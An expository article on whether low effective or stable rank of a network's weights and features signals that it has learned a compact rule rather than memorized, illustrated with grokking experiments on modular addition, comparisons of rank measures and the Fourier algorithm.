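# Low effective rank of weights and embeddings as a marker of structured solutions

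## Memorizing, computing and the rank of a matrix

Effective rank and stable rank are two measures of how many directions a matrix substantially uses. Researchers studying how neural networks learn compute them on a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Several groups have seen effective rank fall at about the time a small network goes from only reproducing its training examples to getting new ones right. The fall might therefore be a marker that the network has found a compact rule.

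A marker of this kind would help distinguish a network that has stored its training answers from one that computes them by a rule that also covers other inputs. Both can answer every training example correctly, so the training score can't separate them. On a toy problem, researchers can test the network on new inputs. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) raise the same question about large language models, whose good answers may come from real understanding or from pieces of the enormous body of text they were trained on. If researchers could tell the difference from the weights, they would not need questions that are certain to be new to the model.

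A network that memorizes may not store each example separately, as a lookup table would. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested this idea by training image classifiers on random labels or scrambled pixels. Networks that had memorized the same random labels from different starting weights disagreed about new images, unlike networks that generalize. The number of times a network had to see an example before it had memorized the whole set could also fall as the set grew, which would be odd for a table filled in one row at a time. A network can also store some answers and compute others. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) takes networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers mixed in, ranks the neurons by an importance score, and assigns the high scorers to the rule and the low scorers to the memorized errors. The two terms used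 from here on therefore name the ends of a range. A *structured solution* is a trained network that computes its answers by a compact rule that also holds for unseen inputs. A *memorizing network* fits its training examples but does no better than chance, or little better, on new ones.

If the labels are random, no label helps predict another, so the weights have to store something separate for each example. A rule reuses the same few intermediate quantities for every input, so a few directions in each weight matrix may be enough. The evidence in Yunis (2026), *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, is consistent with this. In a small network trained on modular arithmetic and a 12-layer network trained on handwritten digits, the rank of the weight matrices fell as the error on new examples fell, and training on random labels gave weights of much higher rank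 than training on true labels. Yunis recommends measuring rank when nobody knows what to look for in the weights.

The reasoning is plausible, but it does not always hold. A layer can project all its inputs onto a single well-chosen line and still keep them distinct, and later layers can then assign any label to each.

### Singular values and exact rank

A weight matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, each output being a weighted sum of the inputs. Take

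$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix A maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These two inputs are perpendicular, and every other input is a combination of them. The factors 3 and 1 are the *singular values* of A, the non-negative numbers that measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Every matrix has such a set, though the outputs generally point in different directions from the inputs. The exact rank is the number of singular values above zero, so A has rank 2.

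Now keep the stronger direction and delete the weaker one:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

B still sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), but it sends (1, −1) to (0, 0). Its singular values are 3 and 0, and its rank is 1. Two inputs that differ only along (1, −1) produce the same output, so no later layer can recover the difference.

If the last entry of B changes from 1.5 to 1.501, the singular values become roughly 3.0005 and 0.0005. The exact rank is 2 again, although the matrix does almost exactly what it did before. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call exact rank ill-posed for this reason. The same problem arises in nearly all trained networks. Training starts from random numbers, which fill every direction, and it can shrink an unneeded direction without ever bringing it to exactly zero. According to *Implicit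 Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the weight matrices of well-trained networks nearly always keep their full exact rank. Graded measures such as stable rank do change during training. In a small image classifier from the same paper, the stable rank of one 512-by-512 matrix fell by about half.

Counting only the singular values above a small cutoff deals with rounding errors, but in large trained networks the singular values tend to decrease gradually, with no gap at which to place the cutoff. *SMoA* (2026) describes the matrices of pretrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, as long-tailed and numerically near full rank. It bases this on measurements in *Small Singular Values Matter* by Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), who also found that language models predict text less well once their small singular values are removed, so those values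 cannot all be noise.

Effective rank and stable rank need no cutoff, because they weight the singular values by size. Ipsen and Saibaba give the example of a matrix with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which has full rank but a stable rank of at most 4/3, however large it is.

### Modular addition and grokking

Most of the evidence on rank and structure comes from modular addition, a small task in which two whole numbers a and b are added and only the remainder after division by a fixed number p is kept, written a + b mod p. Clock arithmetic uses p = 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. With p = 97 there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions, few enough to test a network on every one it did not train on, and random guessing is right 1.03% of the time. The networks receive each number as an abstract symbol rather than as digits, so nothing in the input indicates that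 5 comes after 4.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compare the task to a Sudoku puzzle because the network is given part of the table and has to fill in the blanks. Their paper also introduced the word *grokking* for generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training examples. In their best-known run, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half the table. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but on the other half it showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000 and came close to a perfect score only near step 1,000,000.

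For that run they switched off *weight decay*, a common practice that shrinks all weights by a small fraction at every training step, to show how late generalization can begin. Elsewhere in the paper, on the table that combines permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other adjustments. The time to generalization also depends heavily on the amount of data. With 25–30% of the same permutation table used for training, removing one more percent lengthened the median time by 40–50%.

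On some tables, the network never generalized within the training budget. One was x³ + xy² + y mod 97, where it failed even when trained on 95% of the table, and Power and colleagues concluded that it had in effect just memorized. Such tasks are good test cases for a marker partly because very similar set-ups produce both structured solutions and memorizing networks, and one can tell which is which without looking at the weights.

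For modular addition, we also know the rule the networks learn. They place the numbers around circles, representing them by waves of a few frequencies. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues found that a transformer's internal vectors for the numbers became ordered during training. At step 1,000, the transformer got every training example right but only a tenth of the others. At step 20,000, it got all of both right, and the vectors had a visible structure.

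### Two small networks

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tracked effective rank throughout training in two networks that learn a + b mod 97. Their measurements come up in almost every later step of the argument.

The first is a one-layer transformer that takes three tokens as input: a, b and an equals sign. An *embedding matrix* maps each token to a vector of 128 numbers. Four attention heads carry information about a and b to the position of the equals sign. A block of ordinary weights then expands the result from 128 numbers to 512, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses it back to 128. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts these numbers into a score for each possible answer. Training minimizes cross-entropy, which falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the correct answer.

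The second network has one hidden layer and no separate embedding. Its input is 194 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 that marks a and another that marks b. A first matrix turns this input into 128 numbers, the network squares each of them, and a second matrix turns the squares into 97 outputs. Squaring suits this task because the rule requires products of waves, and the square of a sum contains the product of its terms. The network is trained with squared error to make the correct output exactly 1 and the other 96 exactly 0, which is stricter than requiring the correct output to have the highest score.

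| | Transformer | One-hidden-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 2,822 (30%) | 3,293 (35%) |
| Objective | cross-entropy | squared error |
| Weight decay setting | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Training steps | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Main runs | 30, of which 29 grok | 15, all of which grok |
| 99% training accuracy | by step 250 | about step 9,100 |
| 95% test accuracy | step 6,500 to 21,000 | about step 12,600 |
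| Memorizing runs for comparison | 7 | 5, on random labels |

The *grokking onset* is the step at which test accuracy reaches 95%. This threshold is a convention, and *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), which studies a similar small network on arithmetic modulo 59, uses 90%.

In the transformer, generalizing comes thousands of steps after memorizing, and the gap varies widely between runs, so we can test which of the two events a change in the weights follows. In the other network, the gap is about 3,500 steps in every run, which makes the two events harder to separate. The comparison runs are also imperfect. The seven transformers (the one main run that failed to grok and six with weaker weight decay) fit their training pairs completely but reach between 1.8% and 13.2% accuracy on the rest, so a few have learned a little of the rule. The random-label networks fit only 84% of their training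 labels by the end of training.

"The rank of the network" could refer to the rank of its embedding matrix, its other weight matrices, or its *features*, which are the activations it computes for its inputs. The embedding's rank describes how the network lays out its inputs. For example, 97 vectors arranged in a circle span two directions, however many entries each vector has. The other weight matrices transform those vectors from layer to layer, and the rank of the features depends on both the inputs and the weights. Mehendale and Chopra found that one trained transformer keeps 99% of its test accuracy with about 8 of 97 directions for the embedding, 13 of 128 for the weights leading into the 512-number stage, and 17 of 512 for the features at that stage. Features can need more directions than the weights that feed them, because setting negative numbers to zero bends a flat arrangement of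 points into extra dimensions. Yunis notes that the ranks of the weights and features both fall in deep networks that grok, but a result about one doesn't establish the same result for the other.

Before training, the first matrix of the one-hidden-layer network has an effective rank of 114.6 out of a possible 128, which gives a baseline for reading such figures.

### Two claims

Anyone who sees rank fall and concludes that the network has found an algorithm is relying on one of two claims that are easy to run together:

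1. Structured solutions have low rank.
2. Low rank implies a structured solution.

The claim that networks that grok have low rank is the converse of the claim that networks with low rank have grokked. A study could support the first claim by finding low rank in every network that groks, but it would not test the second unless it also measured the rank of networks that memorize.

Using low rank as a marker depends on the second claim, that low-rank networks have structured solutions, because the user knows the rank and wants to infer the kind of network. The claim can have exceptions, as long as memorizing networks seldom reach so low a rank in the same matrix under comparable training. The first claim, that structured solutions have low rank, determines how often the marker misses them. If some structured solutions keep a high rank, then a high rank doesn't rule out structure, though a low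 rank may still be informative.

Without qualification, the second claim is false, as the networks already described show. The transformer's query matrix, which helps steer its attention, comes down to four directions in the runs that grok and in all seven that do not. Mehendale and Chopra attribute this to the architecture, in which only the query at the equals sign affects the answer. That sign never changes, so each of the four heads needs only one vector. An even clearer case is a simplified model in which Liu and colleagues gave each number an embedding with two entries, so the embedding matrix could not exceed rank 2 whatever the network learned. One such network got 10% of the unseen sums right and another got 90%.

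In both examples the low rank comes from the network's design and not from what it learned. The two-entry embeddings could never have had a higher rank. The query matrix starts out random, with a high rank, and its rank does fall, because training builds up only one direction per head while weight decay shrinks the random remainder. A defender of the marker can fairly answer that what matters is a *fall* in rank, in a matrix whose design would have let training use many directions. This version is the one worth testing, but the test has to account for falls that have other causes, and for networks that lose the rule but keep traces of it. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition without weight decay. It began to generalize and then switched to memorizing, yet its embeddings were periodic. The researchers examined periodicity and did not measure rank, but embeddings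 built from a few waves also span only a few directions.

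## Choosing the matrix and the measure

Whether rank falls, and by how much, can depend on both the matrix and the measure of rank. In one set of experiments on modular arithmetic, the rank of the embedding stayed about the same throughout training while the rank of the next matrix fell. In another network, the stable rank of a matrix dropped by nearly half while its effective rank dropped by less than a tenth.

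### Five ways to count directions

All the measures start from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_Q, where Q is the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. *Effective rank* uses each singular value's share of their sum:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

The exponent is the entropy of the shares. It is 0 if one direction has the whole total and log k if k directions split it equally, and the exponential turns log k back into k.

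Roy and Vetterli proposed this definition in *The Effective Rank* (2007) for signal processing problems that involve adjusting parameters until a matrix loses rank. Exact rank takes only whole values, so gradient descent can't lower it gradually, whereas effective rank can take any value between 1 and Q. Roy and Vetterli proved that effective rank never exceeds the exact rank and equals it only when all the non-zero singular values are the same. Multiplying the matrix by a constant, transposing it or rotating its inputs or outputs doesn't change its effective rank.

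They also used a 1960 result by Campbell to interpret the effective rank. The result concerns R independent random vectors of length M whose variances along M perpendicular directions equal the singular values. All possible products of one entry from each vector form an array with M^R dimensions. As R grows, a smaller number K of these dimensions is enough to reproduce the array with an error that approaches zero, and the R-th root of K approaches the effective rank. In this sense, the effective rank is the average number of dimensions needed per vector.

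*Stable rank* compares the total of the squared singular values with the largest of them:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Stable rank squares the singular values, so a tail of small ones adds little to it. It depends heavily on the largest singular value, σ₁, because the denominator is σ₁², so growth in that single direction pulls the stable rank towards 1.

The *participation ratio* also uses squares, but its denominator includes every direction:

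$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}.$$

Researchers often apply the participation ratio to features, where σᵢ² is proportional to the variance of the data along the corresponding direction. Del Giudice (2020), a tutorial with examples from personality psychology, describes such indices as the number of perpendicular dimensions of equal variance that would be equivalent to the original variables. Like stable rank, the participation ratio barely responds to a tail of small singular values and drops when one direction dominates.

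The fourth measure divides the *nuclear norm*, which is the sum of the singular values, by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}.$$

For k equal singular values, this ratio is √k, so its square gives the number of directions. A tail of small singular values raises the ratio, but by less than it raises effective rank.

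Finally, the *thresholded count* is the number of singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest. It ignores differences in size on either side of the cutoff, so a weak tail counts either in full or not at all. Mehendale and Chopra use a related count, the smallest number of singular directions that account for 99% of the sum of squared singular values. They also track a "spectral inverse participation ratio", the sum of the fourth powers of the shares pᵢ. This rises as the rank falls, since k equal values give 1/k³.

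### A worked example

Suppose a matrix has 113 singular values, as an embedding of the numbers from 0 to 112 might. Ten of the singular values equal 1 and the other 103 equal 0.05. The table gives each measure for the ten large values alone, for all 113, and for all 113 after one of the large values has grown from 1 to 5.

| | Ten values of 1, no tail | With 103 values of 0.05 | One value of 1 raised to 5 |
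|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 10 | 41.9 | 28.2 |
| Stable rank | 10 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Participation ratio | 10 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear over Frobenius norm | 3.2 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Values above 1/1,000 of the largest | 10 | 113 | 113 |
| Directions holding 99% of the squares | 10 | 72 | 10 |

Each value in the tail is a twentieth the size of a strong one, but there are so many that together they make up 34% of the sum, though only 2.5% of the sum of squares. Adding the tail therefore quadruples the effective rank but hardly changes the stable rank.

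The better answer depends on what the tail contains. If the tail is left over from the random starting weights, 10 is more useful. But if the network has spread its memorized answers thinly over many directions, the measure should detect the tail, and stable rank would miss it. This is a good reason to prefer effective rank for distinguishing memorizing networks from structured solutions, despite its sensitivity to noise.

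The last column is a bigger problem for reading a fall in rank as simplification. One direction has grown and none has shrunk, yet effective rank is down by a third, stable rank is close to its minimum, and the 99% count has dropped from 72 to 10. Only the thresholded count is unchanged.

Something similar happens in a real network, the one-hidden-layer network of Mehendale and Chopra, where the strongest directions of the first matrix keep growing late in training. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the matrix's effective rank falls from 114.4 to 104.0, while its stable rank, estimated from the average norms they report, falls from about 43 to about 24. Stable rank also starts to fall earlier. It peaks around the grokking onset, at about step 12,600, while effective rank stays near its maximum until about step 19,000.

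For any matrix, stable rank is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the effective rank, which is at most the exact rank. Reporting both stable rank and effective rank takes little computation and is informative. If both fall together, the matrix is probably becoming concentrated in fewer directions, but if stable rank falls much further, one direction may have outgrown the rest. Plotting the singular values would show which has happened.

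All these measures are relative, so they don't depend on the overall size of a matrix, and a low value means little until one has checked that the network has learned something. When Mehendale and Chopra trained a version of the one-hidden-layer network with too much weight decay, its weights shrank to nearly zero, its first matrix reached an effective rank of 1.0, and its test accuracy stayed at chance.

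A network may need even the directions with small singular values, as Staats and colleagues found with language models. Testing this requires deleting those directions and measuring the effect on accuracy or outputs. The number of directions needed can differ widely from a count based on the singular values. In the transformers that grok, the unembedding needs about 24 directions to hold 99% of the sum of squared singular values but only about 9 to keep 99% of test accuracy.

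### One name for several quantities

Papers on neural networks use the term "effective rank" for several of these quantities. *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) cites Roy and Vetterli but leaves out the exponential, so its effective rank is the entropy itself. To compare layers, it divides the entropy by the rank of the matrix. For the worked example, the entropy is 3.74 and the normalized value is 0.033.

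*Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019) defines effective rank as the nuclear norm divided by the Frobenius norm, following an earlier paper on adversarial robustness. This measure gives 4.7 for the same matrix and cannot exceed 10.6 for any matrix with 113 singular values.

*Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) divides each matrix by its norm, counts the singular values above 0.001, and calls that count the rank. The symbol it uses for the norm usually means the largest singular value, which would put the cutoff at a thousandth of that value. However, the paper uses the same symbol earlier for the Frobenius norm, which would make the cutoff somewhat higher. The example has a rank of 113 with either norm.

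So the same matrix has a rank of 42, 3.74, 0.033, 4.7 or 113, depending on which paper's definition is used. Neither raw values nor percentage changes are comparable across papers unless the definitions match. Raising one singular value from 1 to 5 lowers the effective rank by 33% but the entropy by 11%. Halving the effective rank always subtracts 0.69 from the entropy, which is a 17% drop if the entropy was 4 and a 69% drop if it was 1.

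The normalization used by Yunis and colleagues also makes it hard to compare layers of different sizes. A matrix with R equal singular values has an entropy of log R, so its normalized score is (log R)/R. This is 0.042 for R = 113 and 0.012 for R = 512. The larger matrix gets the lower score even though the singular values are all equal in both. Comparisons of the same matrix at different times don't have this problem as long as R stays the same.

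Researchers who agree on a formula may still apply it to different matrices. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights (a kernel) across an image. Galanti and colleagues flatten each kernel into a row and measure the resulting matrix. Goldblum and colleagues use the singular values of the much larger matrix that maps a whole input image to a whole output image. In a transformer, one can measure each attention head separately or stack the heads into one matrix, as Mehendale and Chopra do. In their transformer, a single head's query matrix can't exceed rank 32, but the stack can reach 128.

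### Single matrices or products

Measuring a matrix alone makes most sense when a nonlinear step separates it from its neighbours. If two matrices act in sequence with nothing between them, the network's behaviour depends only on their product, and many different pairs of matrices give the same product.

Attention is an example. A head multiplies one token's vector x by a query matrix and another token's vector y by a key matrix, and the dot product of the results determines how much attention one token pays to the other:

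$$(W_Q x)^\top (W_K y) = x^\top \big(W_Q^\top W_K\big)\, y.$$

Doubling a row of W_Q and halving the corresponding row of W_K leaves every attention score unchanged but generally changes the singular values of both matrices. Their separate effective ranks therefore depend partly on how training happened to split the scale between them. Weight decay removes much of this freedom because it favours factors of equal size. For the product to have a singular value s, the factors need singular values a and b with ab = s, and the penalty a² + b² is smallest when both equal √s.

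The effective rank of a product also depends on how its factors align. For example, two matrices with singular values 1 and 0.1 each have an effective rank of 1.36. If the strong output direction of the first is the strong input direction of the second, their product has singular values 1 and 0.01 and an effective rank of 1.06. If the strong direction of each matches the weak direction of the other, both singular values of the product are 0.1 and its effective rank is 2. Training can therefore lower a product's effective rank by aligning its factors, without changing the singular values of either.

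AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, tracked two adjacent matrices and their product through training. Their network takes an arithmetic question as four tokens, looks up a 128-number vector for each in an embedding matrix E, joins the four vectors and passes them to a first weight matrix W. A hidden layer and an output layer follow. They had found that the embedding step affects whether grokking occurs. A similar network given plain integers instead generalized on modular addition without delay but failed on modular multiplication. With embeddings, it learned both after a delay.

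The rank of the product EW fell in all three training set-ups tested: weight decay of 0.001, weight decay of 0.005, and weight decay of 0.001 with a higher learning rate for the embedding. The rank of W fell early, while the network was fitting its training examples, then levelled off and fell again as the network grokked. The rank of E stayed largely stable throughout.

Measuring only the embedding would have revealed almost no sign of grokking. The rank of W fell twice, and someone measuring only W could have mistaken the first fall, which belongs to memorization, for the marker. AlquBoj and colleagues conclude that rank alone does not capture the onset of grokking, in part because the rank kept changing after generalization in just one of the three set-ups. However, they don't specify which rank measure they plotted, and a stable exact rank or thresholded count for E would be much less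 surprising than a stable effective rank. Their Fourier analysis found clear peaks in embeddings trained on modular addition, so an embedding may well acquire periodic structure without losing much rank.

In other networks, rank fell during training. It fell in all the weight matrices of the one-layer transformer that Yunis and colleagues trained with weight decay of 1.0. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, the effective rank of a small network's embedding fell from about 48 when the network began to generalize to about 12 after much longer training, and the participation ratio and stable rank also fell. The paper leaves open why this result conflicts with the stable embedding of AlquBoj and colleagues, because the two studies differ in architecture, modulus and training procedure. Weak weight decay could explain the stable embedding, since it would leave more of the random starting weights in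 place. But the paper points out that weak decay should also let the embedding grow large, and in its own experiments with a fixed weight norm, larger norms went with more compression.

The transformer of Mehendale and Chopra falls somewhere in between. Of the 29 runs that eventually grokked, 21 had done so by step 15,000. At that step, the number of directions holding 99% of the sum of squares was lower in those 21 runs than in the other 8, by 26% for the embedding, 67% for the matrix leading into the 512-number stage and 75% for the matrix leading out of it. The embedding would therefore be a poor choice if one could track only one matrix in this network.

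### Measuring features

One can measure the rank of features by recording a layer's activations for a set of inputs as the rows of a matrix and computing the matrix's singular values. This rank excludes weight directions that the inputs never reach, so it reflects what the network does more closely than the rank of the weights does.

Measuring the rank of activations also requires choosing which inputs to use and whether to subtract the average row. The inputs matter because a memorizing network could have quite different features on its training examples and on new ones. If all activations share a large constant part and the average row is not subtracted, that part forms one dominant direction and pushes stable rank towards 1, even when activations for different inputs differ in many directions. Mehendale and Chopra subtract the average row.

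Less obviously, the effective rank also depends on whether it is computed from the table itself or from its covariance matrix, whose singular values are proportional to the squares of the table's. If the 113 values in the worked example came from a table of features with the average row subtracted from every row, the effective rank would be 42 for the table and 12 for the covariance matrix. Both are correct applications of Roy and Vetterli's formula. The participation ratio avoids this ambiguity in practice because its usual definition specifies the squares of the table's singular values.

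Features are a good complement to weights for modular addition, because the model can be run on every possible input. For large models, weights have a practical advantage because measuring them doesn't require choosing a representative set of inputs.

### The baseline for a random matrix

A matrix of independent random numbers has unequal singular values, so its effective rank is below the maximum even before training. For a large square matrix of normally distributed entries, effective rank is about 80% of the maximum, and the percentage approaches 100% as the matrix becomes more elongated. The one-hidden-layer network's first matrix, which is 128 by 194, therefore starts at 114.6, below its maximum of 128.

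Stable rank starts much lower. The largest singular value of a random m-by-n matrix with entries of variance 1 is close to √m + √n, and the sum of the squares is close to mn, so

$$\text{stable rank} \approx \frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2}.$$

A random 128-by-128 matrix has a stable rank of about 32, and a random 128-by-512 matrix has one of about 57, although both have 128 singular values. A stable rank of 32 in a trained 128-by-128 matrix could therefore look like strong compression, even though a random matrix of that size has the same stable rank.

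The baseline for a product of two trained matrices is a product of two random matrices, because multiplying random matrices makes the singular values more uneven. Some directions happen to be strong in both factors and others weak in both. When Mehendale and Chopra wrote the same 128-by-194 matrix as a product of two random matrices with an inner dimension of 128, its effective rank before training was 92.7 instead of 114.6. Comparing a trained product with a single random matrix would wrongly attribute this difference of about 22 to learning. For features, the baseline is an untrained network of the same design on the same inputs.

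The choice of baseline can change how a result is interpreted. At step 20,000, the unfactorized one-hidden-layer network gets every unseen sum right, and the effective rank of its first matrix is 114.4. Training barely reduced this from the 114.6 of the random initial matrix, but comparing it only with the maximum of 128 would make it look like a modest compression of about a tenth.

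## Working out what rank the algorithm should have

Mehendale and Chopra's two networks solve the same task. One has a first matrix whose effective rank is close to that of a random matrix, while the other has an embedding that needs about 8 directions. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many directions each network's method of addition requires. For modular addition, researchers know the algorithm in enough detail to work this out.

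### The Fourier algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned a + b mod 113 from 30% of all input pairs. Mehendale and Chopra later copied the transformer's design.

The embedding places each number on several circles. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113, so its coordinates are cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a). With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle once in order. With k = 14, adding 1 to a moves it 14/113 of a turn. There are 56 distinct frequencies, because k and 113 − k give the same waves apart from a sign.

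The attention heads and the 512-number stage then multiply these coordinates and combine the products, which adds the two angles. With α = w_k a and β = w_k b, the coordinates of the sum are

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\cos\beta.$$

The remainder takes care of itself, since the angle for 120 is the angle for 7 plus some whole turns.

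Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c the score

$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c.$$

This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise, though sometimes only slightly. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 steps is almost a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network therefore adds up the scores from a few *key frequencies*, which are all 1 for the right answer but usually differ from each other for a wrong one.

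### An example with modulus 5

Modulus 5 is small enough to do by hand. At frequency 1, the numbers 0 to 4 sit 72 degrees apart:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sine | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

To add 3 and 4, take the cosine (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 and the sine (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. These are the coordinates of 2, which is the right answer. The scores for each candidate are:

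| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum of both | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to get the answer right. Adding the other raises the *margin*, the gap between the correct output and the largest wrong one, from 0.69 to 2.5. It also makes all the wrong outputs equal, which happens only when a network uses every frequency equally.

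The two rows of the first table are the columns of the embedding matrix at frequency 1. They are perpendicular and have equal length, so both singular values are √2.5 and the effective rank is exactly 2. With both frequencies, there are four such columns and the effective rank is 4.

The same holds for any modulus. If an embedding contains only K frequencies, the vector for a is

$$\sum_{k} \big(\cos(w_k a)\,u_k + \sin(w_k a)\,v_k\big),$$

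where u_k and v_k are fixed vectors. All the embeddings are then combinations of 2K vectors, so the rank is at most 2K. The readout follows the same rule, since it needs one cosine and one sine of c per frequency.

With K circles, effective rank equals 2K only if the circles are round and all the same size. With three round circles, one a fifth as large as the others, it is 5.1 instead of 6. Leftover noise raises it. The 2K rule therefore predicts the number of strong directions better than it predicts effective rank.

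### Checking the prediction

The last two matrices of the transformer have no nonlinearity between them, so Nanda and colleagues studied their product, which maps the 512 activations to 113 scores. They identified five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each contributes a sine and a cosine wave, so the product should have rank 10. The best approximation built from those ten waves differed from the actual matrix by less than 0.55% of its norm. The embedding contained a sixth frequency that the rest of the network hardly used, so the embedding's rank would overstate the algorithm's rank by two.

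The number of key frequencies varies even when only the random starting weights change. Four more runs with the same settings used three or four, so the predicted rank ranges from 6 to 10, including the first run. Networks trained with weight decay used two to five key frequencies across other training-set sizes, a two-layer version, and the moduli 53 and 109. The count of two may be too low, since those two frequencies explained only 64% of the variance in that network's outputs.

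Some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, had up to nine key frequencies. Their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies, even in runs that solved the task almost perfectly. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed longer training and that dropout encourages redundancy.

With this much variation, the predicted rank has to come from the frequencies of the same networks whose rank is measured. Mehendale and Chopra compared the two in their transformers. On average, 4.2 frequencies held 90% of the embedding's Fourier power (the summed squares of its wave components), which predicts about 8 directions. Keeping 99% of test accuracy took 7.7 directions in the embedding and just under 9 in each of the two matrices after the 512-number stage. The agreement is good, though it depends somewhat on the 90% cutoff, since a stricter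 one would count more frequencies.

The matrix leading into the 512-number stage needed a rank of 13, more than two per frequency. This may be because attention has already formed some of the products, so the matrix has to read waves in a + b as well as in a and b. Two of the four attention heads in Nanda and colleagues' transformer formed such products.

A recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time and updates an internal state, gives a similar result. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found six frequencies in such a network trained on addition mod 113. Its embedding, its readout and the matrix feeding the state each needed 12 directions for full accuracy. In further runs with 30% to 70% of the table, the number of frequencies varied from six to eight, and the rank of these three matrices was always twice that number. The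 matrix that updates the state, however, needed 32 directions.

Even here, the effective rank would differ from the 12 directions the algorithm uses. The 12 largest singular values of the embedding made up 85.4% of the sum of all its singular values. If the remaining 14.6% were spread evenly over the other 101 directions, the effective rank could be as high as 25.

### Structured solutions of high rank

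The first matrix of the one-hidden-layer network has separate inputs for a and b, so each frequency can take up to four directions, a cosine and a sine for each of a and b. Mehendale and Chopra found that about 45 of the 48 possible frequencies held 99% of this matrix's Fourier power. Those frequencies could take up to 180 directions, more than the 128 the matrix has, so a working solution should fill the whole matrix. The matrix's effective rank of about 114 fits that prediction, but random numbers should give about the same rank.

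Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights for this kind of network by hand. A hidden unit with frequency k has the following weights for a, b and each answer c:

$$\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k a}{p} + \varphi_1\Big), \quad \cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k b}{p} + \varphi_2\Big), \quad \cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k c}{p} + \varphi_1 + \varphi_2\Big).$$

The unit adds the first two waves and squares the result, which produces a wave in a + b along with several unwanted waves. The shifts φ₁ and φ₂ are random and differ from unit to unit. They cancel in the wave for a + b − c, so that wave adds up across units, while the unwanted waves keep their random shifts and average out. Summed over all frequencies, the outputs form a spike at the right answer. Gradient descent on squared error reached nearly the same weights without weight decay.

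These weights are simple to describe but do not have low rank. One line of algebra describes all of them, yet with p = 97 and enough hidden units, the first matrix has rank at least 192 out of a possible 194.

Gromov also showed that replacing a and b with their squares in the formula gives a network for a² + b². There are only 49 different squares mod 97, so the rank of the first matrix can't exceed 98. This is roughly half the earlier rank, although the rule is no simpler.

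### Loss and architecture

Squared error gives a network a reason to use every frequency. Its target, a spike at the correct answer, is a sum of all the waves in equal amounts:

$$\frac{1}{97} + \frac{2}{97}\sum_{k=1}^{48}\cos w_k(a+b-c), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{97}.$$

Mehendale and Chopra point out that leaving out one frequency changes the outputs by √(2/97), or 14% of their size. A network with only four frequencies could match at most 9/97 of the target's squared size, so it would have a large error even if its highest output were always correct.

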